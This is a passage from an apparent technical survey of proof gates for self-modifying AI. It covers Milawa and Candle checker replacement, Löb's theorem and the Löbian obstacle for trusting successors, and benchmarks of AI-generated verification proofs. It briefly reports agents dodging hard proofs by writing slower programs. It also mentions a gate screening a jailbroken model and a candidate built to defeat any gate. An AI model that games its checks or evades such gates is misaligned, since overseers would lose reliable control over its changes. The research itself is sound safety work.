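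HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4's logic is stronger. The result therefore moves some of the trust to HOL4 instead of eliminating it.

A program that only reported errors would satisfy this theorem, as it would CakeML's, so Davis and Myreen ran the complete series of replacements on Jitawa, which took five days. Myreen (2019) gives 16 hours for the same proofs on a state-of-the-art but unverified runtime. Either time is tolerable if a system replaces its checker once, but not if it does so every day.

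The HOL4 work uncovered two small bugs. The kernel's initial table of functions had an omission, and the kernel accepted definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to use either bug to prove a falsehood, but many people had read the kernel and Davis's dissertation carefully without catching either one. This weakens the argument that human review is enough for a simple checker. Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

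### What the fidelity claim rules out

A new checker cannot satisfy the fidelity claim if it proves theorems that the old one could not. Level 11 accepts much shorter proofs than Level 1, but the two levels prove exactly the same theorems. A system under this rule could keep making its checker faster, but it could never adopt a new axiom, even a true and useful one. Löb's theorem makes it much harder to admit a checker with a stronger logic.

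The fidelity claim does permit a useless checker, since one that rejects every proof satisfies it trivially. A system that installed such a checker could not then prove the claim for a replacement, so it would be stuck unless it had already proved it for one. Davis made the higher levels accept all lower-level steps as well, but he did this for convenience, and the kernel does not require it. The designers of a self-modifying system should make it a condition of replacing the checker.

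Repairs are easier than under the fixed-gate rule. If the first checker accepts some invalid proofs, a replacement that accepts only part of what the first accepts still satisfies the fidelity claim. However, the flaw might also let someone prove a false claim about a worse checker, and any false theorems already on the list would stay there.

Milawa can also replace only one of its parts, the proof checker. The command loop, the test that `switch` applies and the runtime all stay fixed, so the system cannot repair a bug in any of them. In that sense Milawa still has a fixed gate, although the proof checker inside it can change.

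### Candle

Milawa's logic is weak and few people use it. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a well-established prover for higher-order logic, which is far more expressive. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a theorem, much like Milawa's, that every fact Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. This proof is also in HOL4.

In the theorem, "exports" refers to output on a special channel that only the kernel controls, so untrusted code cannot use it to output a theorem it has not proved. By default, this channel prints to the same place as ordinary output. A proof gate that used Candle would have to separate the two, because otherwise a hostile program could print a line that looks like a theorem.

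Candle relies on the LCF design, whose guarantee traditionally depends on the type system of the programming language. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) instead identifies a few requirements sufficient for soundness and describes how Candle was built to satisfy them. The soundness of the whole prover then follows from the soundness of its kernel. Tactics can create theorems only through the kernel, so they don't need their own soundness proofs. However, they have to go through the primitive steps every time they run, whereas Milawa verifies a tactic once and then skips those steps.

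Candle's developers have also improved its kernel. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they added a fast function for calculation and extended the soundness proof to cover it. They then added nearly the same function to HOL4, the prover in which they had verified it. This is a sensible way for people to upgrade a checker, but it requires a second prover and rebuilding the checker, whereas Milawa's `switch` command changes the checker while the program runs.

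### svenvs

*svenvs*, a 2026 code repository by emberian, contains proofs of several theorems about replacing Candle's kernel in the way that Milawa's checker is replaced. The project builds a proof gate for an untrusted program that may modify its policy, its tools and, in principle, the checker.

One of the project's basic invariants is that a human operator can always return the system to a state defined as "home". The program may rewrite its own recovery mechanism only with a proof that the new one is no weaker and still finishes before a deadline. The definition of "home" stays fixed, and it is impossible to prove that the operator chose it well.

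The theorems about the checker were proved against the actual CakeML and Candle code. According to emberian, they show that replacing the kernel in place is safe exactly when the new kernel is a sound extension of the old one, and that soundness survives any number of such improvements. Loading new code also leaves all the running code intact. As in Milawa, someone has to connect the logic to the executable program, and emberian did this for one modified rule, which turns a proof of a = b into a proof of b = a.

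No kernel has been replaced this way. In the live demonstrations, a program adds a derived rule to its own tools and uses it, and a controller that balances a pole on a cart revises its policy, but neither change affects the kernel. Candle's verification guarantees that code a user enters cannot modify the kernel, so a replacement would need an outside program to recompile the kernel, move the existing data and resume. Each step has a proof, but emberian has not run them together.

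The repository documents these limits openly. After every update, an automatic process rechecks the core theory in HOL4 from scratch, but not the theorems about the real CakeML and Candle code, which require a much larger installation. The tests with AI are also small. In one, the gate checks each action of a jailbroken Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters, which provides little evidence about verifying changes to a large model.

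The only assumption that emberian still lists as open, `loeb_reflection`, would allow a sound kernel to certify a successor with a stronger logic. According to the repository, the proof is missing because of a lack of processing power and memory rather than a gap in the argument. The proved changes to the checker do not depend on this assumption, because they make checking more efficient without strengthening the logic.

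## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor's proofs

Milawa's later checkers can prove only what the first one could, and emberian's work on Candle still lacks the assumption that would let a kernel certify a successor with a stronger logic. Both limits come from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem restricts what a system can prove about the reliability of proofs it has not yet checked, including its successor's future proofs.

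### The two theorems

Let T be a logic that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check, such as the logic of Lean, Rocq or HOL4. Proofs are finite texts that arithmetic can describe by coding them as numbers, so T can express the sentence "T has a proof of φ", which we write as □φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent T does not prove its own consistency:

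T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem is that, for every sentence φ,

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that T proves anyway. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, so if T proved ¬□⊥, T would also prove ⊥.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

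- **Necessitation:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **Axiom K:** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **Axiom 4:** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a sentence λ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods supply a λ for which T proves λ ↔ (□λ → φ), so λ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. λ → (□λ → φ), by the choice of λ.
2. □λ → □(□λ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
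3. □λ → (□□λ → □φ), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □λ → □□λ, by axiom 4.
5. □λ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □λ → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. λ, because λ is equivalent to line 6.
8. □λ, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose version v₀ reasons in T and is considering a successor v₁ whose gate also uses T. The successor will install a further version w only after finding a proof in T that w is safe. By examining v₁'s code, v₀ can prove

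v₁ installs w → □Safe(w).

But v₀ needs to know that

v₁ installs w → Safe(w).

The argument still needs □Safe(w) → Safe(w) for every w, meaning that w is safe if it is provably safe. v₀ could avoid the problem by checking v₁'s proofs one at a time, but v₁ has not found them yet. If v₀ could already work out everything v₁ would do, it would gain little from a smarter successor.

We could try adding the missing link to T as an axiom, with □ now meaning provability in the enlarged logic, since the successor uses that logic too. The budget controller shows why this fails. T proves that the version `.request`, which pays every request in full, is unsafe. The new axiom applies to every version, including this one:

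T ⊢ □Safe(.request) → Safe(.request).

By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ Safe(.request). T now proves both that `.request` is safe and that it is not. Because every statement follows from a contradiction, the gate would accept any change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor built much like itself. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares worked through the obstacle for agents that need a proof before they follow an untrusted suggestion, the kind Kumar and Fallenstein later put in Botworld. If such an agent and its successor both use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites.

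The Gödel machine has the same problem, and Fallenstein and Soares found a second one. A target theorem must show that switching is strictly better than keeping the present software. But the machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, its present proof searcher might "prove" anything, and might by luck install the best possible program. Switching could not be strictly better than that, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem.

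Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let φ[k] be a sentence about a number k, and suppose T proves that, for all k above some point, φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then φ[k] has such a proof for every large enough k. The paper applies this to two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a short proof that the other will cooperate. Both copies find the proof and cooperate. The result is welcome in this case because finding the proof makes the sentence true, whereas a proof that `.request` is safe would not make it safe.

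Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a separate limit in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. It applies to any gate that always reaches a verdict, whether or not the gate uses proofs. They construct a candidate that computes the gate's verdict on that candidate, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. No such gate can therefore accept every improvement and reject everything else. A sound proof gate would reject this candidate and miss one real improvement, which is a small loss. The Löbian obstacle is more serious because it affects ordinary successors, not just ones designed to defeat the gate.

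### Weaker logics and postponed tasks

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that T₆'s theorems are true. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, where the argument stops working. Extending the levels to infinite ordinals doesn't help, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it.

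Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried a rising chain, in which T₀ proves that T₁'s theorems are true, T₁ proves the same about T₂, and so on. The obvious version is inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof, so T₀'s trust in T₁ becomes trust in itself, and Löb's theorem applies. They blocked this step by making each level's new axiom conditional on the number n not being the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Arithmetic can prove this condition for each n separately but not for all n at once. The resulting logics are consistent, but they prove that ZFC is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

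The procrastination paradox shows why such chains contain falsehoods. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything unchanged until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. The paradox requires only that each version trust the next one's reasoning. An agent using plain ZFC escapes it because the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from proving that waiting is fine, so it presses the button.

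Yudkowsky (2013) describes a general theorem of this kind, proved by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each logic in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which means that none of them is true of the ordinary natural numbers. In the button example, every agent proves that the button gets pressed at some step, but that step is not an ordinary natural number.

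A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agent's argument is an induction without a base case. If the chain of successors has to end, the button will get pressed. This is correct, and a deadline is a good remedy for a task like pressing the button. But a system intended to run indefinitely has no last version, so it cannot rely on a deadline for every task.

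The obstacle is weaker than its reputation suggests for invariants, which are the properties that a proof gate most naturally protects. Fallenstein and Soares report Fallenstein's result that an infinite rising chain of sound logics exists if each logic trusts the next only for statements of the form "for every l, ψ(l)", where a computer can check ψ(l) for any given l. Their example is "up to time l, the AI does not destroy the world". The heater's 2-kilowatt limit also has this form, since it has to hold at every step, but a task such as "someone eventually presses the button" does not. An agent using this chain can justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

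### Which replacements the obstacle affects

Under the fixed-gate rule, the builders assume once, from outside, that whatever the gate's logic proves is true. No version has to prove this, so Löb's theorem does not affect the chain. The theorem does mean that the builders cannot fully verify their arrangement in the gate's own logic.

Nor does it affect a checker that is only a faster route to old theorems. Milawa's fidelity claim is that whatever the new checker N accepts, the original could have proved, or

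□_N φ → □φ.

Both sides are about the existence of proofs. Löb's theorem restricts only the step from □φ to φ, which the claim does not include.

The obstacle applies when a successor may change the replacement mechanism itself. The old version must then prove that whatever the new mechanism accepts will also be safe, which requires the missing step from "provably safe" to "safe". Proving the successor safe until its next replacement is no longer enough, because the gate that checks later versions may have changed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* says the obstacle rules out fully certifying a structural successor, and suggests approximate trust over a limited period instead. That claim is too broad, because many successors leave the gate and its logic unchanged.

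### A reflection principle in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar set out to build software for the case where the mechanism may change. Earlier solutions existed only as pen-and-paper proofs. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, Fallenstein thought that theory alone might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lay.

The work uses two copies of higher-order logic (HOL). Outer HOL is the logic of the proof assistant HOL4, in which the theorems were proved. Inner HOL is a copy of that logic represented as data inside outer HOL, much as `Prog` represents controllers inside Lean. Let ⌜φ⌝ be the inner copy of a statement φ. The goal was to prove, in outer HOL, that if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ is true.

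Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that everything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it. A model is an interpretation that assigns sets to the symbols and makes the axioms true. But outer HOL cannot prove that any model exists, because it would then prove its own logic consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed that HOL has a type μ as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is an uncountable infinity that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The model is then built using the elements of μ as its sets.

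A gap remained, because "⌜φ⌝ is true in the model" is about elements of μ, while φ may be about numbers or programs. Fallenstein and Kumar closed it by constructing a model in which every inner symbol denotes a copy of its outer counterpart. For example, the inner function that adds 1 acts on the copied numbers as the outer one acts on the originals. Their software works through a formula from its smallest parts upward and proves that the inner and outer meanings match. It cannot handle statements about μ itself, because μ cannot contain a copy of itself. According to MIRI, the greatest unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one definition to apply to many types.

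This principle works only once because outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal, while the inner proof may use only the ordinary axioms. If the inner proof also assumes one inaccessible, the outer argument must assume two. An agent that started with seven inaccessibles would run out after seven replacements, as with T₇.

### How the two counters cancel

Fallenstein and Kumar avoid running out by leaving the number of cardinals as a variable, a technique called model polymorphism. They define two expressions:

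- LCA t means, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before.
- Safe t v means that version v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates.

The gate in the first version, v₀, installs a new version v only with a proof in inner HOL of

(A) ∀t. LCA t → Safe t v.

The software proves, in outer HOL, that for every v,

(B) if inner HOL proves (A), then ∀t. LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v.

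Moving from "provable" to "true" therefore uses up one cardinal. To show that the gate keeps v₀ safe, we prove ∀t. LCA t → Safe t v₀ in two cases.

For t = 0, ordinary verification shows that v₀ behaves safely before any update.

For t + 1, assume LCA (t + 1). Installing an update uses one of the t + 1 updates, so we need to show that every v the gate admits is safe for the remaining t. The gate admitted v, so inner HOL proves (A). By (B), LCA (t + 1) implies Safe t v. We assumed LCA (t + 1), so Safe t v holds, and therefore so does Safe (t + 1) v₀.

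Suppose we want v₀ to be safe for three updates and assume three cardinals. Applying (B) uses one, which leaves two for the reasoning in the successor's proof. Two are enough because the successor has to be safe for only two updates. Each update reduces both the number of cardinals available and the number required by one.

Because the conclusion about v₀ has the same form as (A), a successor with an equally general mechanism can pass the gate by the same argument, and so can its own successor. Nobody has to choose a number like seven at the start, because each proof covers every t. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, since (B) concludes Safe t v from a stronger assumption than the one in (A).

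The remaining assumption is LCA t for every t. It holds in a model of HOL that can be constructed from ZFC plus a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity with infinitely many inaccessibles below it. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such cardinals exist, but set theorists have studied them for decades without finding a contradiction. A real self-modifying system would be much more likely to fail because of a mistake in the processor model.

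The software consists of about 1,800 lines of ML code and about 1,000 lines of proof script. Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-modifying system itself for later. They also did not build an extensible version of HOL, which would accept a new checker given a proof that the checker is sound, and so could adopt a stronger logic. Milawa instead requires a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems that were already provable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, recommended a grant of $36,750 for toy agents of this kind. Kumar and Fallenstein reported on that project in 2017, with their Botworld agent still unfinished.

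### Letting a language model extend the logic

Amin's *climber*, a small Lean project, lets a logic grow stronger. It begins with a weak propositional logic, B, whose formulas contain only "implies", "false", basic statements and a symbol for "provable in B". A language model proposes a new axiom schema (a pattern that covers infinitely many axioms) with a Lean proof that every instance is true. If Lean accepts the proof, *climber* adds the schema to the logic. Amin proved in Lean that any logic built this way proves only true formulas and never a contradiction.

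One example is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. It is true in ordinary logic, but B cannot derive it. Amin proved this using the three truth values 0, ½ and 1. The formula a → b has the value 1 if a is no greater than b, and otherwise the value of b. Every formula B derives has the value 1 whatever the values of its variables. But if p is ½ and q is 0, then p → q is 0, (p → q) → p is 1, and the whole formula is ½. Once Lean has accepted a proof that Peirce's law is true, the extended logic can use it.

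The other example is a reflection principle, □_B φ → φ, where □_B means "provable in B". Its certificate is the theorem that B is sound. The extended logic then proves that B is consistent, which B cannot do. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the new axiom concerns proofs in B, not proofs in the extended logic. The result is modest, because B has no rules for its provability symbol and so fails to prove its own consistency for a simpler reason than the one in Gödel's theorem.

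Amin describes *climber* as a propositional skeleton with a single level of reflection. Its provability symbol always refers to B, so another reflection principle cannot yet apply to the extended logic. Amin estimates that giving the symbol a level number would take about 50 lines of code, and regards the remaining work as engineering. But Amin also lists the proof theory of iterated reflection among the open questions for self-modifying systems.

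The language model's contributions are also modest. In a typical run, Lean admits textbook principles such as Peirce's law and double-negation elimination ("if not-not-φ, then φ"). Either one turns B into full classical propositional logic, so adding the other contributes nothing. The gate checks that an extension is true, but not that it is new. Lean, which checks every extension, never changes, so *climber* shows how a system behind a fixed gate could work with many logics, but not how it could replace the logic that the gate relies on.

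### Weaker logics that avoid the theorem

Other researchers have weakened the logic until Löb's proof fails. Dan Willard, a logician, built systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they are too weak to prove that every two numbers have a product, which also makes them a poor basis for verifying software. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences, and proposes two weaker ones that do not. *Self-referential theories* (2020) builds on earlier results that a truthful machine can either know, in a limited sense, that it is truthful or know its own exact code, which a program that rewrites itself almost certainly needs. The second result does not require the machine to know that it is truthful.

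*Strongly-normalising agents*, an unfinished 2015 draft by Bak, uses type theory, the kind of logic behind Lean and Rocq. An agent accepts a statement only when it has a proof, written in a language in which every program finishes. It can accept another agent's conclusion by receiving the proof and checking it, but this does not establish trust in proofs that a successor has yet to find. The draft breaks off at the section on how agents reason about their own values.

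### Keeping one logic for good

Chlipala thinks the Löbian obstacle need not arise. In reply to a reader who raised it under *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala proposed choosing one formal system at the start, including its language, rules and method of checking proofs. Every later version would then come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists, so nobody would have to develop a new logic or prove one consistent.

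The best argument for this position is that most useful requirements concern a system's behaviour rather than proofs. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the source program should, and a controller is safe if it stays within its budget. The same logic can express and prove these properties for the thousandth version as well as for the first, however much more capable the later version is. A fixed logic also allows better search methods and faster checkers like Milawa's. The theorems proved so far suggest that existing logics are strong enough for much of this work. Ebner verified a JavaScript engine in Lean, and Georges Gonthier used Coq to verify the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, also prefers work that assumes a "fixed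 meta level" and lets the AI above it become very powerful.

This reply is convincing if a system's builders are willing to choose its standard of proof, but it does not solve Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem, in which the agent itself has to justify keeping or changing that standard. Under Chlipala's proposal, the system keeps its gate because the builders made it impossible to remove, and the system has no proof that the gate's logic is sound.

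The other drawback is that the chosen logic can never prove some true statements, including its own consistency. A successor that needed a stronger axiom to verify a better design could never get approval, even if every mathematician accepted the axiom. Chlipala also expects that proof assistants better suited to AI will have to replace Lean and Rocq. A fixed logic allows new software to check the same proofs, but if its rules turned out to be inconsistent or too weak, people would have to choose another logic and start a new chain.

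## The cost of producing the proofs

A permanent choice of logic determines which proofs the gate will accept, but a person or program still has to produce a proof for every change. Proposing changes is already quick. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds of rewriting in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. By contrast, engineers who verified large programs by hand needed years for the first version and sometimes another year for a single new feature. If proofs take longer to find than candidates take to write, candidates will have to wait for proofs, and the prover's speed will limit how fast the system can improve.

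### Verification by hand

The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers verified in Isabelle. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C. The proof that this code does only what its specification allows takes about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of code. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years, or a little over 400 lines of C per person per year. The proofs for CompCert are 8 times as long as its code (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, *Cobblestone*, 2026).

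The first version of a self-modifying system has to be verified only once, so the work of verifying each later change matters more. When the seL4 team added one feature, a new kind of access token called a reply capability, re-verification took about a person-year. The new code needed proofs, and many existing proofs needed substantial updates. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) likewise describes proof maintenance as a continuing human effort for seL4, in addition to the new proof obligations each change creates.

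*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects which suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the theorem's statement. At that rate, a statement twice as long needs a proof four times as long, which is a good reason to divide large theorems into smaller ones.

### Automated proof on seL4

FVEL, an earlier attempt to automate seL4's proofs, trained two language models on existing ones and asked them for complete new proofs. It proved 88 of 1,077 test theorems, about 8 percent. He and colleagues instead ask a model for one step at a time and let Isabelle's own tools do much of the work:

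1. Isabelle reports the current proof state (the remaining goals and their assumptions). A small language model, trained on about 182,000 examples of states and next steps, suggests 128 steps.
2. Isabelle tries each suggestion. Simple rules repair some of the failures, for instance by replacing the name of a lemma that doesn't exist with the most similar real name.
3. Two tools, QuickCheck and Nitpick, search the resulting states for counterexamples. The system discards any state that has one, along with duplicates.
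4. The system ranks the remaining states by the probabilities that the model assigned to the steps leading there, and continues from the best ones.
5. If the search fails, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool calls outside automatic provers to try to finish the 16 most promising states.

This system proved 89 percent of the still-valid theorems in the same test set. Across three test sets, including one from parts of seL4 absent from the model's training data, it proved 77.6 percent, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 percent.

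The improvement is large, but the 77.6 percent of theorems that the system proved account for only 36.2 percent of the lines in the original human proofs, because it does best on theorems with short proofs. When the human proof was longer than ten lines, the system succeeded about 20 percent of the time. A successful proof took 139 minutes on average, though 58 percent took less than 10 minutes.

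Cobblestone, a tool by Kasibatla and colleagues, makes better use of failed proofs by keeping the parts that work. A language model writes a whole proof, and Cobblestone runs it in a mode that continues past errors, then starts again on each part that failed. The tool proved 48 percent of a sample from a standard collection of Coq projects, and 38 percent of a sample from a project published after the main model's training data ended. A run cost $1.25 and took 14.7 minutes on average. The main model was GPT-4, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

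### General-purpose agents

Newer models need less specialized tooling. In the vericoding benchmark, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, models solved 27 percent of its Lean tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) retested 423 of those tasks. With its reasoning mode off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent of them under nearly the original rules, which allowed five attempts.

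Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3 percent of the tasks within 10 calls to the model and 95.0 percent within 50. The extra calls helped most on the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. The model had solved 20 of them after 20 calls and 42 after 30, so a gate that stopped after 20 calls would have refused many provable programs. The first 10 calls cost about 15 cents per task at list prices. A more elaborate method, in which one agent directed others through a tree of partial proofs, solved only 67.8 percent of the tasks within 50 calls.

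In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tried a similar approach on much harder material. They removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a new proof of each lemma. Whenever Coq rejected an attempt, the agent received the error and the unproved goal and could try again, up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79 percent on the first attempt. Each lemma took 321 seconds on average and the longest took 4.7 hours, for a total of about 380 hours.

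Iris has been public for years, so the model's training data may have included the original proofs. However, apart from trivial one-line cases, its proofs differed from the originals. The agent also proved 72 lemmas in the unfinished Lean version of Iris, for which no Lean proofs existed.

A more serious limitation is that experts had already chosen the lemmas. Iris's developers spent a decade working out which intermediate statements make its main theorems provable, and Kan and colleagues removed only the proofs. The prover gets the same help in the seL4 tests. Nobody will have prepared such a list for a program that an AI system has just written.

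### Whole programs and real changes

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents without most of that help on 43 Lean projects modelled on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code, find any lemmas they needed and prove every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects.

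The number of completed projects is the better measure for a proof gate, because one missing proof blocks a change. The projects average 63 specifications each. Failures clustered, typically where a group of specifications depended on a few invariants that the agent never found. If each proof had instead failed independently 12.7 percent of the time, the agent would almost certainly have completed no project of average size. The agents produced 82 complete solutions, including those from a variant of the test that supplied the code. In the median solution, over 70 percent of the proof lines were in helper lemmas, and 80 of the 82 solutions had at least one helper lemma used for two or more specifications.

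Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler but less efficient program. The programs met every specification, so this was not cheating. But a self-modifying system would have the same incentive at every change, and could become slower with each version unless its specification also limited running time.

Vero's agents build programs from scratch, while *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to existing software, using 500 real bug reports from Python projects. A typical fix alters two functions and 14 lines. Verifying everything the new code calls would be infeasible, so Ma and colleagues prove only the new code correct, using a translation that a verifier can handle. They describe the unchanged functions with axioms, which they test on many inputs but do not prove.

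About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples, so the proofs caught real errors. With a correct formal specification to work from, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95 percent of the issues, compared with 85 percent without one. But it gained nothing when it had to write the specification itself. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the faulty ones constrained only part of the required behaviour. A gate with one permanent invariant avoids this problem at the top level. The new components inside each version still need specifications, and writing those correctly is part of the work of each change.

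Several large projects show how quickly agents can now build verified software. Ebner's JavaScript engine took four weeks, and de Moura's small language took a weekend. According to a June 2026 talk on Lean's website, computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The proof is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. New proof strategies still required human insight, and reasoning about function calls took two days.

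None of these projects measured how much work the next change took. The best evidence comes from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, whose engineers keep rewriting it for new processors. According to the same talk, Son Ho of the SymCrypt team says the team verifies code faster than it can write it. Proof is therefore not always the bottleneck. But cryptographic functions have unusually precise specifications, and the comparison is with human programmers, who write code far more slowly than AI agents.

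### Seventeen million lines for one theorem

Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much longer than any of these. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, about 100 times the length of seL4's main proof. The independent checker nanoda still accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over 3. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof.

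Five days after the original release, a version appeared that was about 230 times shorter, at 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The length of an AI system's first proof is therefore a poor guide to how much proof a theorem needs. A gate could accept a bloated proof at once, and shortening it afterward would be worthwhile if later versions of the system had to reuse or repair it.

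The achievement shows that AI systems can find extremely deep proofs and that checkers can handle the result, but it is much weaker evidence about programs that keep changing. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis never changes, and Lean's library already contained a formal version of it. A theorem about a program refers to the program's code, so every edit changes the theorem and may invalidate lemmas that were true of the old code. The six weeks that Alpöge and Claude needed would also be far too long to spend on each change. Most proof obligations for software are much shallower than the Riemann hypothesis, but there are many of them, and new ones keep arising.

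### Slow proof assistants

Even when an agent knows which steps to take, the proof assistant may be slow to carry them out. In *Prototyping a Scalable Proof Engine*, Rosario (2025) calls verifying large programs in Rocq or Lean "painfully slow". The main cause is the proof engine, the software that applies tactics and tracks the remaining goals. Rosario knows of no widely available engine with strong performance guarantees, and presents a design whose running time grows only in proportion to several important measures of a proof's size.

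The talk on Lean's website describes a small test of this problem. The program reads a number and then repeats two assignments n times, first doubling a variable and then subtracting the original number from it. Each repetition leaves the variable's value unchanged, so each needs the same short argument, and a program twice as long should take twice as long to verify. With Lean's default tactic framework, verification time grows faster than that. If an engine re-examines the whole remaining goal at each of n steps, and the goal's size is proportional to n, the total work grows with n².

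Lean's developers have built a new framework, SymM, which keeps the time proportional to n up to at least 1,000 repetitions. SymM shares repeated parts of a goal instead of copying them and reuses information from earlier steps. Velvet, a program verifier that runs inside Lean, had been about three times slower than Dafny, an established verifier that relies on automatic solvers. After moving to SymM, Velvet was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary tests.

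Slow proof steps are a particular problem for automated search because most of the steps it tries are useless. In one part of seL4, a single proof step takes more than a minute. At that speed, trying one batch of 128 suggestions in sequence would take over two hours. The search became practical only after He and colleagues stopped Isabelle from repeating unrelated work.

### Counterexamples before proofs

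A proof attempt can fail because the candidate is faulty or because the prover is too weak. A counterexample, which can often be found in seconds, establishes that the candidate is faulty and shows the proposer what to fix. In work by He and colleagues, a model suggested 8,445 steps while proving one basic seL4 theorem about overflow in signed arithmetic. Of these, 44.2 percent led to duplicate states, and 52.3 percent of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, which left about 2,250 worth pursuing.

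Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured the benefit in a setting small enough to examine completely. Each program combines eight binary inputs in pairs through a tree of seven gates. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 programs. A repair agent must find the program that matches a hidden target. When it submits a wrong candidate, the verifier returns an input on which the candidate fails and the correct output for that input.

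An agent that ignored these counterexamples and tried the programs one by one needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, about half of the 2,187 candidates. An agent that skipped every candidate inconsistent with an earlier counterexample averaged 10.42 calls and never needed more than 35. That average is about what one would expect if each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining programs, since about 11 counterexamples would then reduce the 2,187 candidates to one.

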